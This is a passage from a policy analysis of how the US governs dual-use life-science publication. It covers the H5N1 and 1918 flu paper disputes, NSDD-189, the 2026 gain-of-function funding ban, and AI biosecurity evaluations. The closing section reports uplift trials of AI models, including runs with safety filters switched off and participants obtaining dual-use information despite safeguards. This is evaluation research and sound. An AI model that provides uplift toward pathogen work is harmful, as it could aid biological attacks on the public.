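Lawrence Wein, a business professor at Stanford, and a co-author modelled the health and economic losses that might follow if someone put botulinum toxin into the American milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish their paper on 25 May 2005, according to Check's *Bioterror paper gets online* (2005). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and asked PNAS to withdraw it. The journal agreed to delay it indefinitely, as the FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2005) reported. HHS had held the power to classify information since December 2001 but did not use it in this case.

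The delay held back less information than HHS might have hoped, because reporters already had advance proofs and Wein described his scenario on the opinion page of the *New York Times* on 30 May. Some scientists who had reviewed the paper thought it rested on alarmist assumptions. They wanted it rebutted rather than censored, but other scientists could hardly rebut it without seeing the model.

Representatives of the journal and the academy met government officials to discuss the officials' concerns. The academy's council then decided to publish the article as accepted, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, a 2017 report that reviewed all these disputes. The paper was online by 29 June. Stewart Simonson, the HHS official in charge of emergency preparedness, said he regretted the decision. The Congressional Research Service quoted his warning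 that if the academy was wrong, "the consequences could be dire" and HHS would have to deal with them. His concern was reasonable, since the people who made the decision would not have to manage an attack.

The new biosecurity board played no part because it did not meet until 30 June, according to the NSABB's *Summary of Inaugural Meeting* (2005). Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, suggested in a commentary published beside the paper that the board use it as a case study. The case fit poorly into a system built around laboratories, because Wein and his co-author had handled no pathogen and no biosafety committee would have had a reason to look at their work before they wrote it up.

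### The 1918 influenza virus

In 2005, researchers submitted a paper to *Science* describing how they had reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. *Nature* was then considering a related paper on some of the virus's genes. During peer review at *Science*, the researchers were advised to consult federal health experts. The HHS secretary's office later raised its own concerns, and the government asked the NSABB to review both papers.

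In September the board advised the journals to publish. It wanted the authors to write more about the benefits for public health and the government to examine how laboratories should contain the virus. *Science* published its paper on 7 October with an editorial, but without the text changes the board had recommended, according to the National Academies.

A week later Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, cited NSDD-189 to explain the government's power over such a paper. Officials could give advice and deserved a thoughtful hearing, he wrote, but they "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" just because they consider it sensitive. If a paper was too dangerous to publish, the government should classify it. He also thought the board should treat its review as a one-off and return to developing general principles.

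Kennedy described the rule accurately, but the case barely tested it. The board and the journals agreed on publication, so nobody learned whether officials could actually classify a finished paper, or what a journal would do if the board advised against publishing one.

### The H5N1 papers

That disagreement came six years later. In 2011 a team in the United States submitted a paper to *Nature*, and a team in the Netherlands submitted one to *Science*. Both teams had American government funding, and both papers reported laboratory-made forms of H5N1, a highly pathogenic avian influenza virus, that could spread through the air between mammals.

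The NSABB received the two manuscripts in November 2011. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), two of its founding members, wrote in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that the board probably had not anticipated what a problematic paper would look like until it saw these manuscripts. Board members feared that anyone with basic virology skills could use the details to make a virus capable of causing a deadly pandemic.

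In December the board unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the research, its possible benefits and their safety precautions. It asked for a way to give the missing details to researchers with a legitimate need, such as those preparing for a pandemic.

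That arrangement ran into three areas of law and policy:

- **Freedom of information law.** Anyone may request unclassified information that a federal agency holds, unless one of nine exemptions applies. This is true even if the government doesn't own the information. An agency that kept the missing details in order to share them selectively might therefore have had to release them to everyone. The law doesn't make an agency collect data that its grantees hold, so the details would have been safer outside the government, but then someone else would have had to run the system.
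- **Export control.** Details that the authors agreed to withhold could lose the fundamental research exclusion, so sharing them with a foreign scientist might require a licence. Influenza research depends on laboratories in many countries, so this would have affected many of the people the board wanted to help.
- **NSDD-189 and the board's own powers.** The directive barred agencies from imposing the omissions. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that, on the advice of counsel, it had no authority to redact manuscripts. The authors and journals would have had to cooperate voluntarily.

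Practical objections were at least as serious. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened public health and influenza experts to consider the manuscripts. Some participants pointed out that there was no practical way to limit access. They also thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed, because the researchers' methods were not new. The experts concluded that it would be impossible in practice to share the details with scattered groups around the world and still keep them confidential, but that such a system might be useful for other research in future if countries could agree on security, access and liability.

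Critics complained that WHO had invited so many influenza virologists that the outcome was never in doubt. But the experts also had reason to worry that withholding results from some countries could undermine a 2011 framework for sharing influenza strains and information. Countries had agreed to that framework partly because Indonesia and others felt that they supplied samples without getting their share of the benefits.

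The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers and further information about the research. It voted unanimously for full publication of the *Nature* paper. On the *Science* paper, it voted 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions after further changes to the text. It also urged the government to "expeditiously" develop a way to provide controlled access to sensitive scientific information. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June.

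Soon afterwards, in April 2012, the government revised the board's charter and removed the board's original power to review particular experiments that raised new or especially complex problems. The board's later advice on risky research concerned general policy, much as Kennedy had recommended in 2005.

### Could officials have classified the papers?

Officials would have had trouble classifying these papers, because an ordinary grant may give the government too little control over a result. The H5N1 researchers wanted to publish, and a 2005 policy commission cited by the National Academies said that most grants for unclassified work leave it to the researcher to seek classification.

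Restricting the milk paper would also have raised a constitutional problem if Wein had done the work without federal money. The National Academies found that the First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to restrict private research results, even those that could be useful for bioterrorism. The government has more leeway over research it funds, but its authority may still be limited.

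The Dutch paper was even harder to restrict. An American official could perhaps have classified the copies held by NIH, but would have needed the Dutch government's help to keep scientists in the Netherlands from discussing their own experiment. The Dutch government relied instead on its export controls, which led to discussions in the Australia Group, whose members coordinate such controls.

Even a lawful order would have come late, because scientists usually discuss their results with colleagues before they submit a manuscript. Imperiale and Casadevall judged classification of the H5N1 papers "impractical and unfeasible" because the researchers had done the work in an unclassified setting. Classification would also have defeated the board's purpose, since few of the foreign health researchers who might need the details would have had American security clearances.

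Classification was legally possible in some cases, but it was not a realistic option for finished papers funded by ordinary grants. Officials could ask for changes or a delay, but journals could refuse.

### Useful science saved, or a gap left open?

Supporters of openness can argue that the rule worked as Reagan's officials intended. HHS wanted PNAS to withdraw a paper for reasons some scientists considered weak, and the academy was free to disagree after hearing the department's case. The NSABB unanimously opposed full publication of the H5N1 papers in December, then supported publishing revised versions in March. If its first advice had been binding, the government might have suppressed research that virologists considered useful for tracking dangerous strains. At a National Academies workshop on the dispute, Robert Cook-Deegan, a science policy scholar, argued for a presumption of openness,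 partly because access to information helps other countries protect themselves.

The change in the H5N1 vote is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. The members had new information and revised papers, but they also knew that the government could not make anyone withhold the details. Someone who still considered the details dangerous might have voted to publish because withholding them was no longer workable. Six members still opposed publishing the *Science* paper.

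Imperiale and Casadevall viewed the rule less favourably, describing it as a binary policy with "nothing in between". They wrote that editors faced with that choice have almost always published alarming influenza papers in full, usually after asking for more about safety and often with an editorial on the scientific benefits. In a paper for the academies' 2017 review, Imperiale and David Relman, another founding member of the NSABB, argued that some biology belongs in the gray area that the Corson panel described in 1982. Imperiale pointed out that the United States had a large technological lead when Reagan signed the directive. Now that other countries had caught up, he thought it might make sense to slow the spread of a dangerous result for a time. Other participants drew the opposite conclusion, because foreign scientists could publish similar work whatever Americans did.

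The complaint that there was no middle course is right about what happened, but it blames the directive too much. Authors and editors were still free to omit details. The H5N1 plan failed at its second step, getting those details to the right people. If a president had withdrawn the directive, freedom of information law and export control would still have been obstacles, and there would still have been nobody to run the system. A new statute could have done more, because freedom of information law exempts material that another federal law protects from disclosure.

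In 2013, researchers at California's health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They voluntarily left the genetic sequence out of their publication, with the agreement of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, which promised to keep it confidential until an antidote existed. Without the sequence, other scientists could not check the finding or start work on a countermeasure. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, a later analysis of the case, raised the possibility that withholding it had increased the overall risk. Further research showed that available antitoxins did work against the toxin.

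Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the researchers knew, since publishing it would have made the toxin easy to produce. But the alarm was mistaken, and secrecy made the mistake harder to find. The case supports a limited delay more than an open-ended one, and it suggests that anyone who withholds a result should immediately arrange for independent scientists to test it.

*Nature* had already decided against such arrangements in 2012, when its editors adopted a general policy of not removing key findings or distributing them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, the journal's editor, told the academies' committee that redaction prevents proper peer review and follow-up research. He also raised the questions that had stopped the H5N1 plan and were still unanswered: who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients, and how a university could keep the information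 confidential once it arrived.

### What the 2017 review found

The academies' 2017 committee, chaired by Harold Varmus, a former NIH director, and Richard Meserve, a lawyer and physicist, examined how the country handles dual-use results. In keeping with its assignment, it offered findings but no recommendations. Casadevall was a member, so the committee could draw on the board's experience with H5N1.

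The committee reported that the NSABB, which could only advise, had reviewed just six manuscripts:

| Subject | Received | The board's advice | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza virus (two papers) | September 2005 | Publish, and explain the public health benefits | *Science* and *Nature* |
| Genetic diversity of smallpox virus | November 2005 | Publish, with added context on safety and benefits | *Science* |
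| An experimental anthrax vaccine | November 2011 | Correct scientific weaknesses and reduce the risk of sensational coverage | *Vaccine* |
| H5N1 influenza (two papers) | November 2011 | Omit key details; after revision, publish | *Nature* and *Science* |

Some people thought the small number meant that dangerous papers were rare, and others suspected that nobody was spotting them. The committee could not settle the question, because nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors reject or change for security reasons. The evidence it had shows that outright rejection was very unusual. In a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review and none reported refusing a paper on those grounds. *Nature* sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk. But a low rejection rate doesn't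 show that editors had looked carefully, because many journals had no procedure for doing so. Of 155 that answered a 2011 survey, 7.7 percent had a written policy on dual-use research.

Editors who worried about a paper had no systematic way to get advice from government experts. Carrie Wolinetz of NIH told the committee that an email to her office about a manuscript might lead to an internal discussion and possibly an NSABB review, but she acknowledged that the process was not transparent. She doubted that such a rare situation justified a new bureaucracy. Imperiale thought it unfair to leave the job to journals, whose editors and reviewers mostly lack the training for it.

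The committee found that export controls could not fill the gap. They don't restrict conversations among American citizens in the United States, and researchers can avoid the civilian rules by making unrestricted results public. Lawyers who advised the committee warned that stricter rules might encourage scientists to publish quickly and avoid a voluntary security review. Preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, had made this easier. Inder Verma, the editor of PNAS, asked what anyone was supposed to do about a paper that was public before an outside expert had read it.

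Voluntary redaction was also going unused. The government's 2012 oversight policy allowed agencies to request it, but in June 2017 the White House science office told the committee that no agency had reported doing so under the policy.

The committee concluded that after decades of effort there was still little agreement, in the United States or abroad, on how to handle such results. But it found that intervening early in a project is more appropriate than intervening at publication and likely to work better, because a funding agency can still decline the proposal, classify the work from the start, or agree with the researchers on how to reduce the risks.

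## Can the government restrict biology research without classifying it?

Federal agencies can refuse to pay for an experiment without classifying anything, and since 2012 they have controlled risky biology mainly through the research they fund. The policy the White House approved on 20 July 2026 goes further than earlier ones. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could have serious consequences for society, and it sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. A refusal to fund is fairly easy to reconcile with NSDD-189. But the policy also lets agencies limit information sharing as a condition of an award, while NSDD-189 forbids restrictions on the "reporting" of unclassified research unless a statute provides for them.

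### Is a condition on a grant a restriction?

No scientist has a right to a federal grant. When an agency turns down a proposal, the scientist can look for other money, do the work and publish the results, so the agency hasn't restricted the conduct or reporting of funded research. She can also decline a grant if she objects to its conditions. The directive calls for agencies to settle security questions before an award, and its stated purpose is to control the flow of information. On this view, requiring her to use a safer laboratory or leave out the riskiest step doesn't interfere with anything the directive protects.

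The opposing argument is that NSDD-189's ban would prohibit almost nothing if signing an award counted as voluntary agreement to every restriction in it. The directive covers only federally funded work, and agencies usually restrict that work through the terms of the award. Universities objected to Pentagon clauses requiring approval to publish even though they were free to refuse those contracts. Consent also means less in a field with one dominant funder, since a virologist whom NIH turns down may find nobody else willing to pay for work in a high-containment laboratory.

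The argument from consent is convincing when an agency refuses to fund research, because there is then no funded research to restrict. It is also reasonable for safety conditions, although they limit the "conduct" of research in the literal sense. It fails for a condition that makes a scientist withhold a method or wait for approval before submitting a paper. Such a condition restricts reporting, and the directive makes no exception for restrictions that the scientist has accepted.

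Turning down a study can still serve the same purpose as secrecy. An agency may do so because it expects the published result to help an attacker. The agency then has nothing to classify, but nobody learns the result, including people who might have used it to develop a vaccine.

### The policies of 2012 to 2024

In March 2012, during the dispute over the H5N1 papers, the government issued a policy that stayed close to the directive. It covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental result. If an agency couldn't reduce the risk enough by changing the project, it could classify the work, withhold funding, or ask the researchers to redact their publications voluntarily. The policy referred agencies to NSDD-189 for classification. Officials could therefore request an omission, but they had to classify the research to compel one.

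The 2014 policy moved the first stage of review to universities, which had to set up committees to identify such research and draft plans to reduce its risks. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS issued rules for deciding whether to fund this kind of work. Klotz and Koblentz thought the rules' principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak. Under White House guidance from earlier in 2017, reviewers were to consider whether researchers would communicate their results responsibly, in keeping with any terms of the award. The guidance was based on the assumption that researchers would publish, but it allowed that an award might affect how they did so.

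In May 2024 the White House combined these rules and widened them. COGR wrote that the new policy "vastly expands" the agents, toxins and experiments that universities and agencies had to review. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky work.

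NIH planned to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused dangerous research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days (University of Minnesota, *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*). In June, NIH told researchers that it would terminate or suspend projects (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). The September deadline passed without a new policy, and Britschgi (2025) reported that biosafety advocates feared the administration was backtracking. The replacement came the following July. By then, according to Gounder's *Fauci hearing fact-check*, officials had rewritten the definition of gain-of-function research six times in thirteen years.

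### What the July 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) runs to 12 pages and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two tests. It must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", and it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

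1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
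6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These are almost the same seven outcomes as in the 2012 policy, and they overlap heavily with the "experiments of concern" that Fink's committee named in 2003. The restrictions on such experiments have become much stricter. Fink's committee wanted experts to discuss them before anyone did them. The 2012 policy required agencies to review them. The July policy prohibits federal funding for them if they also meet the test of societal harm. It also drops the fixed list of agents and covers any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm living things, supplies or the environment.

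Borderline work falls into a category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and in serious harm. An agency may fund it only after the independent review body has confirmed that it doesn't meet the definition of banned research. A banned project carries a "substantial risk" of the outcome, while a potential one has a "non-trivial likelihood" of it in the judgment of relevant experts. The policy gives no figure for either, so two careful committees could reasonably put the same experiment in different categories. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm.

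The policy does not prohibit research done wholly by computer (in silico), even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The ban can apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, an approach that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with an outright ban. Universities may still have to look at computational projects, because the policy tells them to evaluate all their life science research, including bioinformatics. That may be why the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) told scientists that the policy applies to in silico work.

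### What it requires of information

The policy's safeguards do not include classification, and NSDD-189 does not appear in the text. The policy deals with dangerous information in other ways.

The definition of serious societal consequences "could include an information hazard", meaning harm that results when people learn something. An agency could therefore refuse a laboratory experiment partly because of what readers would learn from the paper. Scientists must also consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they categorize their own proposals.

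For borderline projects, the scientist and her university must write a risk-mitigation plan. The policy's examples of safeguards include cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory, and "disclosure to journal publishers ahead of manuscript submission and other information sharing management". The policy does not define the last phrase, which could mean advance notice to an editor or a requirement that an agency approve each paper. A later passage, on cover letters to journals, refers to information-related measures "required as a condition of funding", so the drafters evidently expected some of these measures to be compulsory.

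Universities also "will avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the safety and security of research. On a broad reading, this is a duty to withhold research results, much like the "sensitive but unclassified" label that scientists fought after 2001. A narrower reading fits the text better, because the sentence ends a paragraph about how universities oversee projects, and very similar words limit what the review body may put in its annual public report. The drafters probably had in mind records such as risk assessments and laboratory details, though they didn't say so.

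Other parts of the policy favour publication. It emphasises the importance of sharing life science results, and it suggests only that journal editors "could consider" a stricter review of relevant manuscripts. An official summary from ASPR, the federal preparedness office, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, states that the government does not intend the policy to hinder scientists from doing or publishing basic or applied research. The summary also lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's purposes.

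### A proposal under the new policy

The virologist from the earlier example, who works at a public university, wants NIH to fund a study of how a respiratory virus adapts to a new host, a subject close to the fifth outcome on the list. Suppose she designs the study to avoid making the virus more dangerous, but experts still see a non-trivial chance that it will.

| Stage | What happens | How reporting could be limited |
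|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | She states in writing which category the work falls into | Not directly, though an information hazard can count towards a ban |
| University review | A committee of at least five experts works with her on an initial analysis of risks and benefits | Members may have to sign non-disclosure agreements about sensitive details |
| NIH considers funding it | She and the committee write a full assessment and a risk-mitigation plan | The plan may contain limits on sharing information |
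| Independent review | The review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and intelligence agencies may contribute | The body could ask for tighter limits |
| Award | She and the university accept the plan as part of the terms | The limits become binding |
| Annual check | The committee re-examines the plan and sends any changes to NIH for approval | A change could add new limits |
| Unexpected result | If the work may now meet the banned definition, she stops at once and tells NIH within 24 hours | The policy does not explain whether she may publish what she already has |
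| Manuscript | If the journal asks, she describes the safeguards and any required limits in her cover letter | The journal may add a security review, ask for cuts or reject the paper |

The plan and the award are the most important stages, because a limit the researcher agrees to at either stage applies to every later paper from the project. The annual check also matters, because under the July policy a university can accept a mild plan in the first year and face a stricter one in the third. In 1985, officials wanted to settle security questions before an award so that a university would know what it was accepting.

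The rule for unexpected results doesn't settle what happens to a finding that already exists, and earlier disputes began with such findings. The mousepox researchers did not expect their result, and the H5N1 papers were already finished when officials became concerned. Under the July policy, the virologist would have to stop the experiment, but the finding would still be in her notebooks. NIH could ask her to withhold it or try to have it classified, but it would face the same difficulties as before. It could also propose a new condition on the rest of her funding, which she would find hard to refuse.

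She has strong reasons to be cautious, because after a violation she or her university can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life science money for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work falls outside the policy. Compliance is also "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain federal money dishonestly. Universities have refused restrictive Pentagon contracts, but refusing one award wouldn't free a university from these rules, because any university that takes federal life science money must evaluate its other life science projects too. It must also report privately funded work in either gain-of-function category to its main federal funder every year. Universities can't use NSDD-189 to argue against the rules for private projects, since it covers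 only federally funded research.

### Where the policy and the directive conflict

If the virologist's plan required NIH to approve her papers, the project would lose the fundamental research exclusion. The July policy leaves the export regulations in force, so she might then need a licence to discuss some results with a foreign postdoc in her own laboratory. A duty to warn a journal in advance would probably not have this effect, because she would still decide whether to publish. NIH would therefore be wise to require notice rather than approval, even apart from the directive.

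Such conditions are milder than classification. Foreign students could stay on the project, the group could publish most of its findings, and the scientist's university would help write the terms. But the July policy doesn't apply the safeguards of the classification rules to these conditions. Although it requires a general assessment of a project's risks, it sets no end date for limits on sharing information and no standard for how much a plan may withhold.

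Whether such a limit would violate NSDD-189 depends partly on the policy's legal basis. The policy cites Trump's executive order and a section of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. The directive makes an exception for statutes but not for executive orders. If the Act authorises limits on publication, there is no conflict, but if it only gives a general mandate to oversee risky research, it would be a weak basis for controlling what scientists write.

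A president can also override an earlier president's directive, so an agency could argue that Trump's order, which is forty years newer than Reagan's, prevails wherever the two conflict. However, the July policy names the four policies it replaces, and NSDD-189 isn't one of them. Except where it expressly provides otherwise, the policy is to operate "in conjunction with existing federal statutes, regulations, and guidance documents". The better reading is that the July policy and NSDD-189 both remain in force, so agencies should either treat limits on reporting as requests or classify the work. That reading still gives the phrase "required as a condition of funding" little effect.

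### Limits on foreign partners

Congress and the funding agencies have also restricted whom American scientists may work with. These rules limit how research is done, but American biologists can still publish their results for anyone to read, including scientists in the countries affected. Since fiscal 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research in partnership with any of 130 listed organisations from China, Russia and Iran, or with their employees, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). The ban also covers the use of their equipment. It rests on defence authorisation acts, as AAU notes, so it falls within the directive's exception for statutes. NSF plans to replace case-by-case approval with a ban, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese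 institutions*. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that NSF had not defined "research collaboration". By 4 December 2026 NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals on grants, but research groups still wanted changes, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*. The July biology policy adds its own ban on funding life science research in countries of concern, or by listed institutions and individuals elsewhere abroad.

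### Support and criticism

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the July policy as the first explicit government-wide ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He argued in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) that such work can endanger American lives. He also wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that some research is too risky to pursue and that scientists, universities and funders should all answer for how they assess it. Independent review is probably the easiest part of the policy to defend, because an agency that has chosen a project has an interest in finding it safe and the new body is supposed to have no such interest.

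Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had criticised earlier governments for doing too little, but he was unsure what this policy would do. He told *Science* that the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher and thought the government meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She also observed that researchers often can't predict an experiment's result.

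The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supported oversight in principle but objected to combining broad definitions with high penalties. ASM (2026) called the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous work "ambiguous as written". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Hospital infection specialists disagreed in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection prevention at a California hospital, said that ending the research "undermines our primary defense", while Vangie Dennis, a consultant, said the policy showed why careful oversight and transparency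 are important.

The projects that NIH had already paused partly support the complaint about breadth. A Chinese translation of the *Science* report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), puts their number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause the sudden outbreaks that worry the policy's supporters. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. NIH selected all 40 under the 2025 order, and the new review body might release many of them. But researchers who saw colleagues lose a year of work have reason to avoid subjects close to those the policy restricts.

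Fink's committee feared that vague rules on information would drive scientists away from infectious disease research, and that fear applies equally to vague rules on experiments. The list of paused projects shows that officials can apply such rules broadly, though it doesn't show how many scientists have changed fields. Most of the published criticism of the July policy also concerns which experiments may go ahead. The clauses on sharing information have received much less attention, perhaps because nobody yet knows how agencies will use them.

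Separately, critics on several sides want more openness about the reviews themselves. GAO's *High Risk Research* (January 2026) urged HHS to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of research that modifies potential pandemic pathogens. The July policy partly addresses this by requiring the review body to name its members and publish its recommendations every year.

### The guidance that agencies still owe

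Much depends on guidance that the funding agencies were to write after July. The policy's opening section gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, but a later section gives them 120 days, which ended in mid-November 2026. Agencies also had 90 days to set up the review body. In a notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH used the 120-day and 90-day limits and promised to lift the suspension and process the flagged projects once both the guidance and the review body were in place.

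In early September NIH still described those projects as paused on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. News coverage up to early December does not seem to mention any final guidance or any appointments to the review body, though an agency could have acted with little publicity. NIH has also proposed a broader biosafety policy to replace its guidelines on genetic engineering, which are the basis for the local biosafety committees that Fink's committee wanted to use. It took comments on the draft until 19 October.

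The guidance needs to specify what "information sharing management" lets an agency do about publication. An agency might require advance notice to a journal, a delay, or its own approval of the manuscript, and only advance notice leaves the scientist in control of what she reports. The guidance also needs to explain what happens to the data when a scientist halts a project. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees and train researchers, so some may have to write their procedures before these points are settled.

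## Does AI weaken the case for openness?

AI weakens some of the reasons the National Research Council's 2004 report gave for openness in biology, but it does little to make secrecy more effective. Language models can gather published findings and explain them to people who would previously have struggled to use them. Biological AI models, trained on data such as genetic or protein sequences, can turn published data into new designs. But much of the knowledge these systems draw on is already public, and the most capable language models come from private companies, which NSDD-189 doesn't cover. No laboratory trial has yet shown that AI lets beginners complete complex virology work they couldn't otherwise do. The largest trial used models from mid-2025, though, and newer models give more accurate advice.

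### Two routes from open science to misuse

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from large amounts of text, including scientific papers. Someone planning an attack could use one as a tutor, to find scattered results, explain unfamiliar terms and work out why an experiment failed. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biology questions, describes the main concern as language models "lowering barriers" to dangerous knowledge. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from using a model "uplift".

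Biological AI models work with sequences and structures instead of ordinary text, and most of their users are specialists. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) said these models can already design new outer shells for viruses and forecast how a pathogen will evolve. Researchers have also used them to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and have built working viruses from the results. Many of these models are general-purpose, so one that designs a harmless virus to carry a gene therapy might also help someone design a virus that evades a vaccine.

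Pannu said that language models mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while biological models might make a worse attack possible because they could help design a pathogen that doesn't exist in nature. She added that current biological models have significant limitations, and scientists often have to build a design in the laboratory to find out whether it works.

The two kinds of model also depend on different publications. Language models make a paper's methods easier to follow, while biological models need large datasets, so leaving a method out of a paper would hardly affect biological models, and withholding a dataset would hardly affect what a language model can explain. The two routes are becoming less separate, however, because AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, are making biological models easier for non-specialists to use.

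### Tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the research groups SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, tests models on practical problems that come up in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment has failed. Many of its questions include images. Virologists who took the test for comparison averaged 22.1 percent, though they could use any resource except a language model or a colleague.

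AI models overtook expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) early in 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58 percent for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Two of its other recent models scored 55 and 59 percent, and a change in how the company ran the test reversed the order of those two. The VCT therefore no longer separates the strongest models very well.

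A high score shows that a model can give advice a specialist would find useful, but not that anyone could make a weapon with its help. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the documentation for another AI model, the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge" rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The questions also come from experts, who know which details matter, while a beginner may not know what to ask.

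Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much AI models help beginners. They gave eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the VCT, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with access to several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the task sets, and the beginners with models beat the experts on three.

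The models working alone often outperformed the beginners using them, which suggests that people were not getting the best available help. Despite safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information with dual-use relevance.

The trial has some weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did the coding tasks. Everyone knew whether they had AI, and a few participants found some of the test questions online. The effect is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. But participants only had to produce answers, not grow cells or repeat failed experiments.

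### Beginners in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

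| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI models made no significant difference to the main result. The gap on the cell-growing task fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the group with AI models succeeded at it about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

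So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The planners had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Outside forecasters also expected too much, predicting 12 and 27 percent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of these forecasters, which included 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. These overestimates are a reason to be cautious about inferring laboratory success from test scores.

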